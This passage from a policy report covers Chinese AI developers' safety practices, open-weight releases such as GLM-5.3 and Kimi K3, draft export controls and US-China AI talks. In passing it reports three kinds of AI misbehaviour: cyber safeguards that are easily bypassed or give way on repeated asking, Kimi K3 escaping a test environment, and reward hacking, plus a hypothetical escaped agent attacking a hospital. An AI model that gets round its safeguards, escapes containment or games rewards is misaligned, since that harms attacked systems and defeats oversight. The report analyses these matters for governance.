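According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests. The company said it had guarded against cyber misuse by training the model to refuse malicious tasks and adding systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found these safeguards easy to bypass.

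Z.ai also put a safety condition in GLM-5.3's licence. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The condition covers the largest cloud providers but not small companies that might check their customers less carefully.

Other developers have taken narrower steps. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot AI had curbed cyber offence in Kimi, and described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended. A Tencent vice-president told Cui that the company can monitor and stop its agents, and that it automatically blocks high-risk operations.

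The table shows the position of ten major developers in late 2026.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | AIIA pledge of 2024 | Framework for its own models | Safety staff | Other known safeguards or safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | None by June 2026 | Dedicated team | Cyber safeguards and a licence condition for GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | Yes, later | Yes | None by October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
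| 01.AI | Yes, later | Yes | None by October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None by June 2026 | Qwen model team and company security team | Discloses some misaligned behaviour |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes, but absent in 2025 | None by June 2026 | Unclear | Work on reward hacking |
| ByteDance | No | Unclear | Unclear | New department in October 2026 | Plans independent testing |
| Moonshot AI | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Curbs on cyber offence |
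| Tencent | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Monitoring and blocking of agents |
| Baidu | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Co-launched the 2026 agent convention |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to what it has done since. ByteDance never signed them but has announced more resources for frontier safety than MiniMax or 01.AI, which both signed. Commercial pressure may explain more of the difference. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had 382 million active users in June 2026, and the company is moving from chatbots to agents that handle files and use other software. In a recruitment notice, ByteDance's Seed team described safety as a core ability that will decide whether companies can deploy models at scale. This commercial pressure gives ByteDance a reason to prevent failures its customers would notice, but less reason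 to test for a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

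## Open-weight models after DeepSeek

Z.ai could attach a security condition to GLM-5.3's licence, but it could not withdraw the model once the weights were public. Many leading Chinese developers accept this loss of control. Since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the government has come to treat open release as a national asset. Open release conflicts with frontier risk frameworks, which generally assume that a developer can restrict, repair or withdraw a dangerous model.

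### Why open release became a national asset

Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) says R1 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than the world, probably including many Chinese officials, had thought. Foreign developers then quickly adopted Chinese models. In 2025 downloads of Chinese open models exceeded those of American ones for the first time, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an American investment firm's estimate that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

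A download may mean only that someone tried the model once, but a company that builds a product on Qwen has a reason to stay with it. Webster suggests that such companies may also buy Chinese cloud services. Publicity also helps Chinese startups attract investors and staff. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.ai), said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that R1's success changed its leaders' minds. Li also thought Zhipu had to release open models to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's online service.

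Open release also partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of American computing power and was two years behind. Once a developer publishes a model, outsiders can improve it without using the developer's chips, and other companies can run it for their own customers. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it directly, which weakens Nvidia's software advantage. But open release doesn't supply the chips needed to train the next model, so it only partly overcomes the American restrictions.

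The United States also has no legal tool to stop published weights from spreading. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule before it took effect.

Chinese scholars see a further benefit in developing countries. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries that use Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The argument may hold for technical standards, because developers get used to particular tools and formats, but it is less convincing for norms built into a model, since foreign developers can retrain the model to remove them.

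### What a developer gives up

A company that offers a model online runs it on its own computers, so it can read requests, block customers and change the model quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains which of these controls a developer loses by publishing the weights.

| Safeguard | Model offered online | Published weights |
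|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Works until someone finds a way to trick the model | Users can often reverse it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Covers every customer | Covers only copies whose hosts choose to use filters |
| Monitoring and banning users | Possible | Impossible for private copies |
| Repairing a weakness | One update reaches everyone | Old copies remain in use |
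| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains in a model when its weights are released. It adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo this adjustment by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

Attackers may be able to get past an open model's refusals simply by repeating their requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the British institute's cyber tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. The American institute, CAISI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. CAISI added that users who run an open model themselves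 can get round its safeguards however strong they are.

Tse and colleagues' open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework therefore moves the important decisions to before publication.

### Fu Ying's reply to Bengio

Fu Ying gave the best-known Chinese defence of open models at a forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before CnAISDA's launch. According to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she accepted that open source carries risks but said it helps people find and fix safety weaknesses in time. She was more worried that some large companies' models were completely opaque. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models but, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

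Fu later repeated the argument in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* and linked open source to a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people.

Fu was right that openness helps people find faults. The British institute uses open weights for some of its safety research, and outside testers can examine a published model without permission. Open models can also help repair other software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026, because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. According to Axios, Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

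Fixing a fault in a published model is harder. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, its maintainers publish a repair and most users install it, because the flaw puts them in danger. The same is true of a fault that makes an AI agent leak its owner's passwords. But if the fault is that a model will help with a cyberattack, the repair only works if attackers install it, and they have every reason to keep the old version. Fu's argument is therefore strong for accidents but weak for misuse, which was the danger Bengio had raised.

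### Sovereignty and the cost of computing

Chinese experts have since offered other arguments. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026 that open weights are "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. With the weights, a ministry or bank can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Gu's argument relies on the broad meaning of anquan, which includes security of supply. It explains why Chinese institutions want the weights, but not why developers should publish them, since a developer could deliver a model privately to ministries and banks.

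A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a more practical argument. Publishing the largest models changes little, the engineer said, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China's national security with them, and the United States already has better models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 supports the point about computing power. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* notes that ordinary developers cannot run it on their own machines.

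But attackers can rent computing power cheaply. The British institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same run with an older Anthropic model cost about $85. A criminal gang could afford hundreds of attempts, even if it could not threaten a state.

The need for rented computers leaves some room for control. If only a few hundred companies in the world can host Kimi K3, those companies could screen requests much as its developer does. Z.ai's licence condition for very large hosts makes use of this, but it covers only a few hosts and exempts the smaller Flash version of GLM-5.3.

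Tsinghua's CISS took up the subject in August 2026 in a podcast, *Beyond Kimi K3*. CISS deputy director Xiao Qian spoke with Chen Tianhao, a law and policy scholar, and Li Xiaojian, the founder of the company Fangcun Leap. They discussed whether open models could be global public goods, what 60 developers' safety reports showed about testing, and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". They also presented a governance framework for AI agents and discussed safety while an agent is running. Safety measures that work while an agent is running can protect an honest company from its own agent, but someone who downloads a model to attack others can leave them out. Better outside testing would help more with misuse if it took place before release.

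### Kimi K3 and the British tests

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. The launch came just as the British institute was reporting that Chinese open models had become better at cyberattacks.

On 17 July the institute published its comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

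On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute also thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not adapted its methods to them.

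A gap of four to seven months is consistent with Liang's estimate of two years, which described a lag caused by China's shortage of computing power. But the shorter gap is a better guide to how soon dangerous cyber abilities may become public. The British institute treats it as time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the exploit-writing test. The institutes also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly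 defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected one.

The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this offensive work. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The scores therefore exaggerate how much more useful the American models would be to a criminal.

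Insurance Journal (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3 had also escaped a test environment, in an experiment that an American security company ran with free software from the British institute.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment, which had not led the company or the government to delay the release. Both could cite the finding that better closed models existed, but that was a weak reason for confidence because those models had safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent cyberattacks. Moonshot has since curbed cyber offence in Kimi, but it cannot make people who downloaded the July version replace it.

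### What happened during Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights because of the model's cyber abilities. The company promised to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety and security controls, Axios reported. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

The table compares GLM-5.3 with earlier Chinese open models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome.

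| Model | Weights available | ExploitBench score | Average progress on The Last Ones | Estimated lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | Step 11 of 32 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | Step 17 of 32 | No single figure |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% (Z.ai's own test) | No published result | About 4 months |

Z.ai's model card, the technical description published with the weights, calls this an "emergent" ability that grew faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company should have expected it to improve, even if the speed was a surprise.

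According to the card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have made similar progress from those weights without telling anyone. That possibility is a practical reason for Tse and colleagues' advice to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into.

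Outside tests confirmed the danger. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in cyber capability among the open models it had evaluated. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56. Mythos Preview first appeared in April, and Anthropic allowed only organisations it trusted to use it. Within five months, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, but CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is close to Anthropic's result.

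Much less is known about the safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners during the delay. The model card gives scores for coding, office work and cyber skills, and details how Z.ai measured them. It does not name the partners, report any safety test, or describe any change to the model.

GLM-5.3's published score on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, was 84.5 both at the announcement and on the model card released with the weights. Z.ai therefore either did not change the model's cyber ability during the delay or did not measure it again. It could still have trained the model to refuse more requests, but Anthropic's researchers later found the safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai's systems for screening requests protected only the version it ran itself.

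The licence and the notes on testing methods clearly arrived with the weights, as the Italian company Noze observed. Noze dates the release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, while CAISI dates it to two weeks after the launch. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and the Flash version about 441,000 times. Outside developers had also made compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

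The delay was still useful if the partners found and fixed flaws before attackers had the model. It also set a precedent for a Chinese developer to delay a release because of a model's cyber abilities. But it is weak evidence that Z.ai made the model safer. The company did not say beforehand which test result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

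### Tiered governance

Chinese legal scholars have proposed that the state decide which models companies may publish. They call this "tiered governance" (分级管理), because the rules would become stricter as a model became more sensitive. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who each led work on a draft AI law, both support some form of it. Chen Bing of Nankai University gave a detailed version at the Supreme People's Court roundtable:

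- **Basic and general technology:** companies file information with a regulator and may publish.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** companies need a security assessment and face substantial export controls.
- **Core technology that affects national security:** companies in principle may not publish, or may do so only within a strictly controlled group.

Chen's scheme would give the state a chance to stop a release, which frontier safety researchers also want. But a regulator could place a model in the top tier for its commercial or military value, even if it poses no special danger to the public. A less valuable model that could help make a biological weapon might end up in a lower tier.

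The scholar Huang Li suggests sorting models by danger instead. Huang would forbid companies to publish any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. This rule is much closer to the scientists' red lines. But the condition on computer systems would probably cover every strong coding model, including GLM-5.3, so a regulator would have to set a limit on how much help a model may give.

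By late July 2026 the idea of tiers had not become law, but Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining it to the general public. At the commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials had also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. That would help companies keep secrets but would not determine which models are too dangerous to publish.

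### The draft export controls of October 2026

The first concrete proposal came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology.

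| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Export banned |
| Models trained on "important data", the category below | Export restricted |
| Agents above a certain level of performance | Export restricted, or banned if mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| AI that writes or alters malicious code | Export banned |
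| AI that helps find software flaws | Export restricted |
| Sending a restricted model abroad for customers to run | Counts as an export |
| Foreign use through a website, app or programming interface | Does not count as an export |
| Open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licences and similar simplified procedures |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

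The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry was worried about systems that could, on their own, write and change malicious software and threaten critical infrastructure. Two of the entries address that danger directly. Most of the others depend on which data a company used, who the customer is, or whether the technology is important to China's chip industry.

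The treatment of online services fits the logic of frontier safety, because a developer that keeps the weights can still block a dangerous customer. The simplified procedure for open release departs from that logic by making the least reversible way of sharing a model one of the easiest to get approved. Yuyuan Tantian describes approval as almost immediate once a company has filed. It also reports that within a week of the draft's appearance, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary rules, then published their models and licensed them abroad.

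Registration might still matter, because the ministries would learn of a release before it happens and could object. But an automatic licence requires no evidence about what the model can do, so a developer could get one without testing for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks.

The exemption for public technology is harder to avoid, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It leaves GLM-5.3's published weights outside the proposed controls, even though the model is very good at finding software flaws. For a similar future model, the ministries would have to decide whether a general coding model counts as AI for finding flaws, or even for writing malicious code, and if so, whether the simplified procedure applies.

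Public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued the final list by early December 2026, so these details may change.

### Whether Beijing will limit open releases

Webster points out that the state can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wants, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be open.

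Party leaders have never promised unlimited openness, which is one argument for expecting limits. In his July speech at WAIC, Xi encouraged "open source and openness" (开源开放). The phrase dates from a 2017 policy plan, before companies were publishing large language models, and ASPI takes it to mean sharing AI research and technology in general. Xi could therefore close the most advanced models without abandoning the slogan.

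A serious incident is the most likely trigger. Webster suggests that China might face the kind of blame that followed the Covid pandemic if criminals used a Chinese model to shut down hospitals abroad. Somebody might also show that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen. Cyberattacks on China are another possible trigger, although Webster notes that Chinese systems were already vulnerable to skilled foreign governments. By Webster's reasoning, a new open model would change the government's calculation mainly if it helped attackers who have the skill, motive and computing power but are held back by the limits of existing open models.

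Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Anyone who used an open model to organise opposition would still have to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write.

The first argument against limiting open-weight models is that China already benefits from them, while the worst harms are still hypothetical. Officials also have less drastic options, such as requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data. Some Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter any extraordinary danger first, because their models are ahead. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release before it reached the same level.

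This last argument depends on the gap staying large enough. A lag of about four months leaves little time for officials to notice an American incident, agree on its cause and write a rule. The argument also assumes that American companies would report the danger, which might first appear in a model they use only internally. An open-weight model released before the warning could not be recalled.

*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* said in July that China would probably stay committed to open models "for now". The October draft supports that view, because the ministries proposed to make most open releases easy even though a Chinese company had just delayed a model over its cyber abilities. Any future limits are more likely to cover a few models with particular abilities or sensitive training data than to end open release.

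Companies may also close their best models for commercial reasons. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only online. Webster thinks this was probably because Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. In January 2026 Chinese media had reported a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted income from online access. On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. It also followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, so this new source of income may have influenced the decision as much as Xi did.

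## Frontier safety in China's diplomacy

Open-weight models give Chinese diplomats something to offer countries that cannot train their own. The diplomats usually present safety as part of a package that also includes development aid, respect for national sovereignty and opposition to American technology controls. Chinese experts have gone further and proposed international procedures for stopping a dangerous AI project.

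### Three official projects

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, where most guests came from developing countries. In July 2025, China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

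| Project | Safety | Development aid | Sovereignty | Technology controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative (2023) | Human control at all times; testing according to level of risk; action against misuse by terrorists and criminals | More help and a stronger voice for developing countries | Respect for other countries' laws; no use of AI to interfere in their affairs | Opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" |
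| Action Plan (2025) | One of 13 points: testing, sharing information on threats, emergency response | Infrastructure, data and training, especially for poorer countries | One of the guiding principles | Milder: open-source cooperation and fewer barriers |
| WAICO (2026) | Role in testing or restricting models unclear | Central to how China presents it | Details unclear | Li warned in proposing it that AI could become an "exclusive game" |

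The Initiative comes closest to the frontier safety agenda on human control. China asked developers to ensure such control but didn't name any test result that should stop a project. The Action Plan is more practical because it covers emergencies, though most of its other points concern industry, infrastructure and access.

China's emphasis on development matches what many governments want. The organisers of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A Chinese diplomat who offered only dangerous-capability tests would therefore interest few governments. The emphasis on development also suits Chinese companies, which hope to supply models and infrastructure.

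The complaint about coercive measures refers to the United States without naming it. Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The complaint has been harder for China to make since October 2026, when its own ministries proposed export controls on AI.

Li proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, but the dates suggest it didn't start as one. The two now compete for partners. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI that favoured growth. CnAISDA's founders wanted to represent China in technical talks on safety, but Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

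### A proposal for emergency stops

In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a much more specific plan, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led it, and about 40 experts contributed, including people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT. The named writing group came entirely from the conference and Chinese research institutions, so foreign experts advised on a mainly Chinese text.

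The World Internet Conference experts proposed four kinds of international action against catastrophic risk:

- **Limits on mass-casualty uses:** governments would agree on requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, and trace what people finally use the technology for.
- **Early warning:** countries would test frontier models together, use common risk indicators, and report dangerous abilities and misuse across borders.
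- **Rules for key resources:** governments would coordinate how they manage computing power, data and open-source algorithms.
- **Emergency action:** when somebody identified a potentially catastrophic risk, governments could quickly suspend research, restrict money and technology, or halt a model's deployment.

If joint testers found that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the plan would have technical experts classify the risk with support from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Because the risk is so severe, they would pass it to national representatives and, if necessary, heads of government. The governments could then tell the developer to stop work while they investigated.

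The experts leave the hardest decisions open. They do not say what test result would trigger a suspension or what would happen if the developer's government refused. They cite the World Health Organization's emergency committees as a precedent for rapid response, but those committees advise on an outbreak and cannot order a country to act, so they are a better precedent for sharing warnings than for stopping a project. The experts do suggest that a UN platform could gradually create binding duties through international conventions.

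The proposal on resources also conflicts with their criticism of export controls. They want to reduce misuse "at its source" by managing computing power, which could mean denying it to some users. Yet they describe existing controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". They would resolve this by having all countries write the rules together, instead of Washington deciding alone as they say it does now. But a country that expected the rules to restrict its own companies would have a reason to delay them.

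Fair participation is a large part of the plan. According to a count the experts cite, only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven of the major international AI initiatives it covered, and 118 had joined none. The experts also compare American and Chinese private investment in AI in 2024. Their figures, $10.91 billion and $930 million, are a tenth of the correct amounts, but the ratio of nearly 12 to 1 is correct.

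### What happened to the proposal

On 20 March 2026, Zeng chaired a meeting in Beijing to plan a follow-up on frontier risk. According to the World Internet Conference, more than 50 experts took part, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei and MiniMax, and Xue Lan gave one of the main speeches. Zeng wanted to examine where countries agree and disagree about the risks, and whether existing institutions could cope with them. The organisers planned to publish the findings at the conference's 2026 summit in Wuzhen and then produce a report every year. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) appears to be the result, again with co-leads from Zeng's Beijing institute and Cambridge.

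No Chinese government text appears to have adopted the experts' proposal for an international power to halt deployment. Some official texts overlap with other parts of the experts' plan. TC260's 2026 framework calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks and mentions threats to human survival. But the experts had cited TC260's earlier frameworks, and the Action Plan had already included emergency response, so the experts may have been developing official ideas rather than supplying new ones. In July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating models, which is close to the experts' call for shared testing tools.

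The Chinese government's arms control white paper, published in the same month as the experts' plan, was narrower. Concordia AI thinks it was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI risks. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which may explain the focus on chemicals. Concordia AI also found that official summaries of the main sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference did not discuss AI safety, although the conference's own experts had just published a plan for it.

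Speaking about AI in 2023, China's UN ambassador said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. The ambassador did not say whether a company, a government or an international body should press it.

### How the dialogue with Washington restarted

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the talks then stopped for two years. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters that China had used the earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

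New models gave both governments a reason to try again. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment before President Trump's visit to Beijing, pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and said that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities. During the visit, from 13 to 15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

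Research bodies in both countries had kept the subject alive. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes several of the Chinese contributions:

- Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for official talks to resume.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS proposed exchanges on testing methods, joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents.
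- Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed methods for assessing risk.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to share incident reports and testing methods, but only on equal terms.
- Scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

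On the American side, Steven Kelly recounts in *Ahead of Beijing* that he and colleagues from the Institute for Security and Technology held preparatory discussions on loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing. Experts also continued their unofficial dialogues, including one on the digital economy in October 2025. These exchanges gave officials ideas and contacts, but there is no public evidence that any one institute persuaded the leaders to restart the talks.

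The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the AI dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but the first session took place about four months after the summit. China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the September trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade negotiators have the authority to reach agreements between the two governments, but they may know little about how to test a model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts.

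### The September summit and afterwards

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold another round of their dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

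The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement doesn't use the term. The Trump administration applies it to AI in general, so a reader of the American statement could wrongly conclude that the two governments had agreed to discuss superintelligence as safety researchers use the word.

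The channel could help when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. For example, an AI agent might escape from a Chinese company's test and break into an American hospital's network. American officials would have little time to find out whether Beijing had ordered it, and a quick message from the Chinese government could prevent retaliation. But the government could send that message only if the company told it what had happened. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers understand the models while governments have the power to act. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies.

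The summit produced no common test or limit on dangerous models. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned of such an outcome, arguing that support from the leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and approve further steps.

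On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in control of AI. In early December, it was still unclear what, if anything, the November round had produced.

### What each side wants

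The American government's clearest aim is to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also wants warning of serious incidents. But it does not want to give up its lead, and American specialists disagree about whether to use that lead to pressure China. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants "maximum pressure" through export controls alongside a narrow dialogue.

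China's aims are harder to identify. Before the May summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Xiao writes that Beijing has called for serious technical discussions but has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the subjects. Her own list starts with cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, followed by pre-release testing and incident reporting. She also wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks.

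Chinese experts care as much about equal treatment as about the choice of subject. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defines alone, and wants developing countries to have a say. A joint test would therefore raise the question of who decides which dangerous abilities to test for and what counts as a pass, even if both governments wanted to keep the model away from terrorists.

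Open-weight models make that shared aim harder to achieve. Talks that leave out open-source policy might be easier to hold, but they would not address an obvious way for terrorists to get a powerful model.

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* compares what two groups of experts think the two governments could achieve. The specialists in US-China relations thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. People who took part in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. They know more about what Chinese and American experts can agree on in private, but they may overestimate what officials can accept.

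### Chinese views on slowing the frontier

Some Americans want governments or companies to slow the development of the most powerful AI models, but Trump does not. In September he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi repeated that people must control AI. A Chinese official considering a slowdown would therefore have to ask whether the American government would take part.

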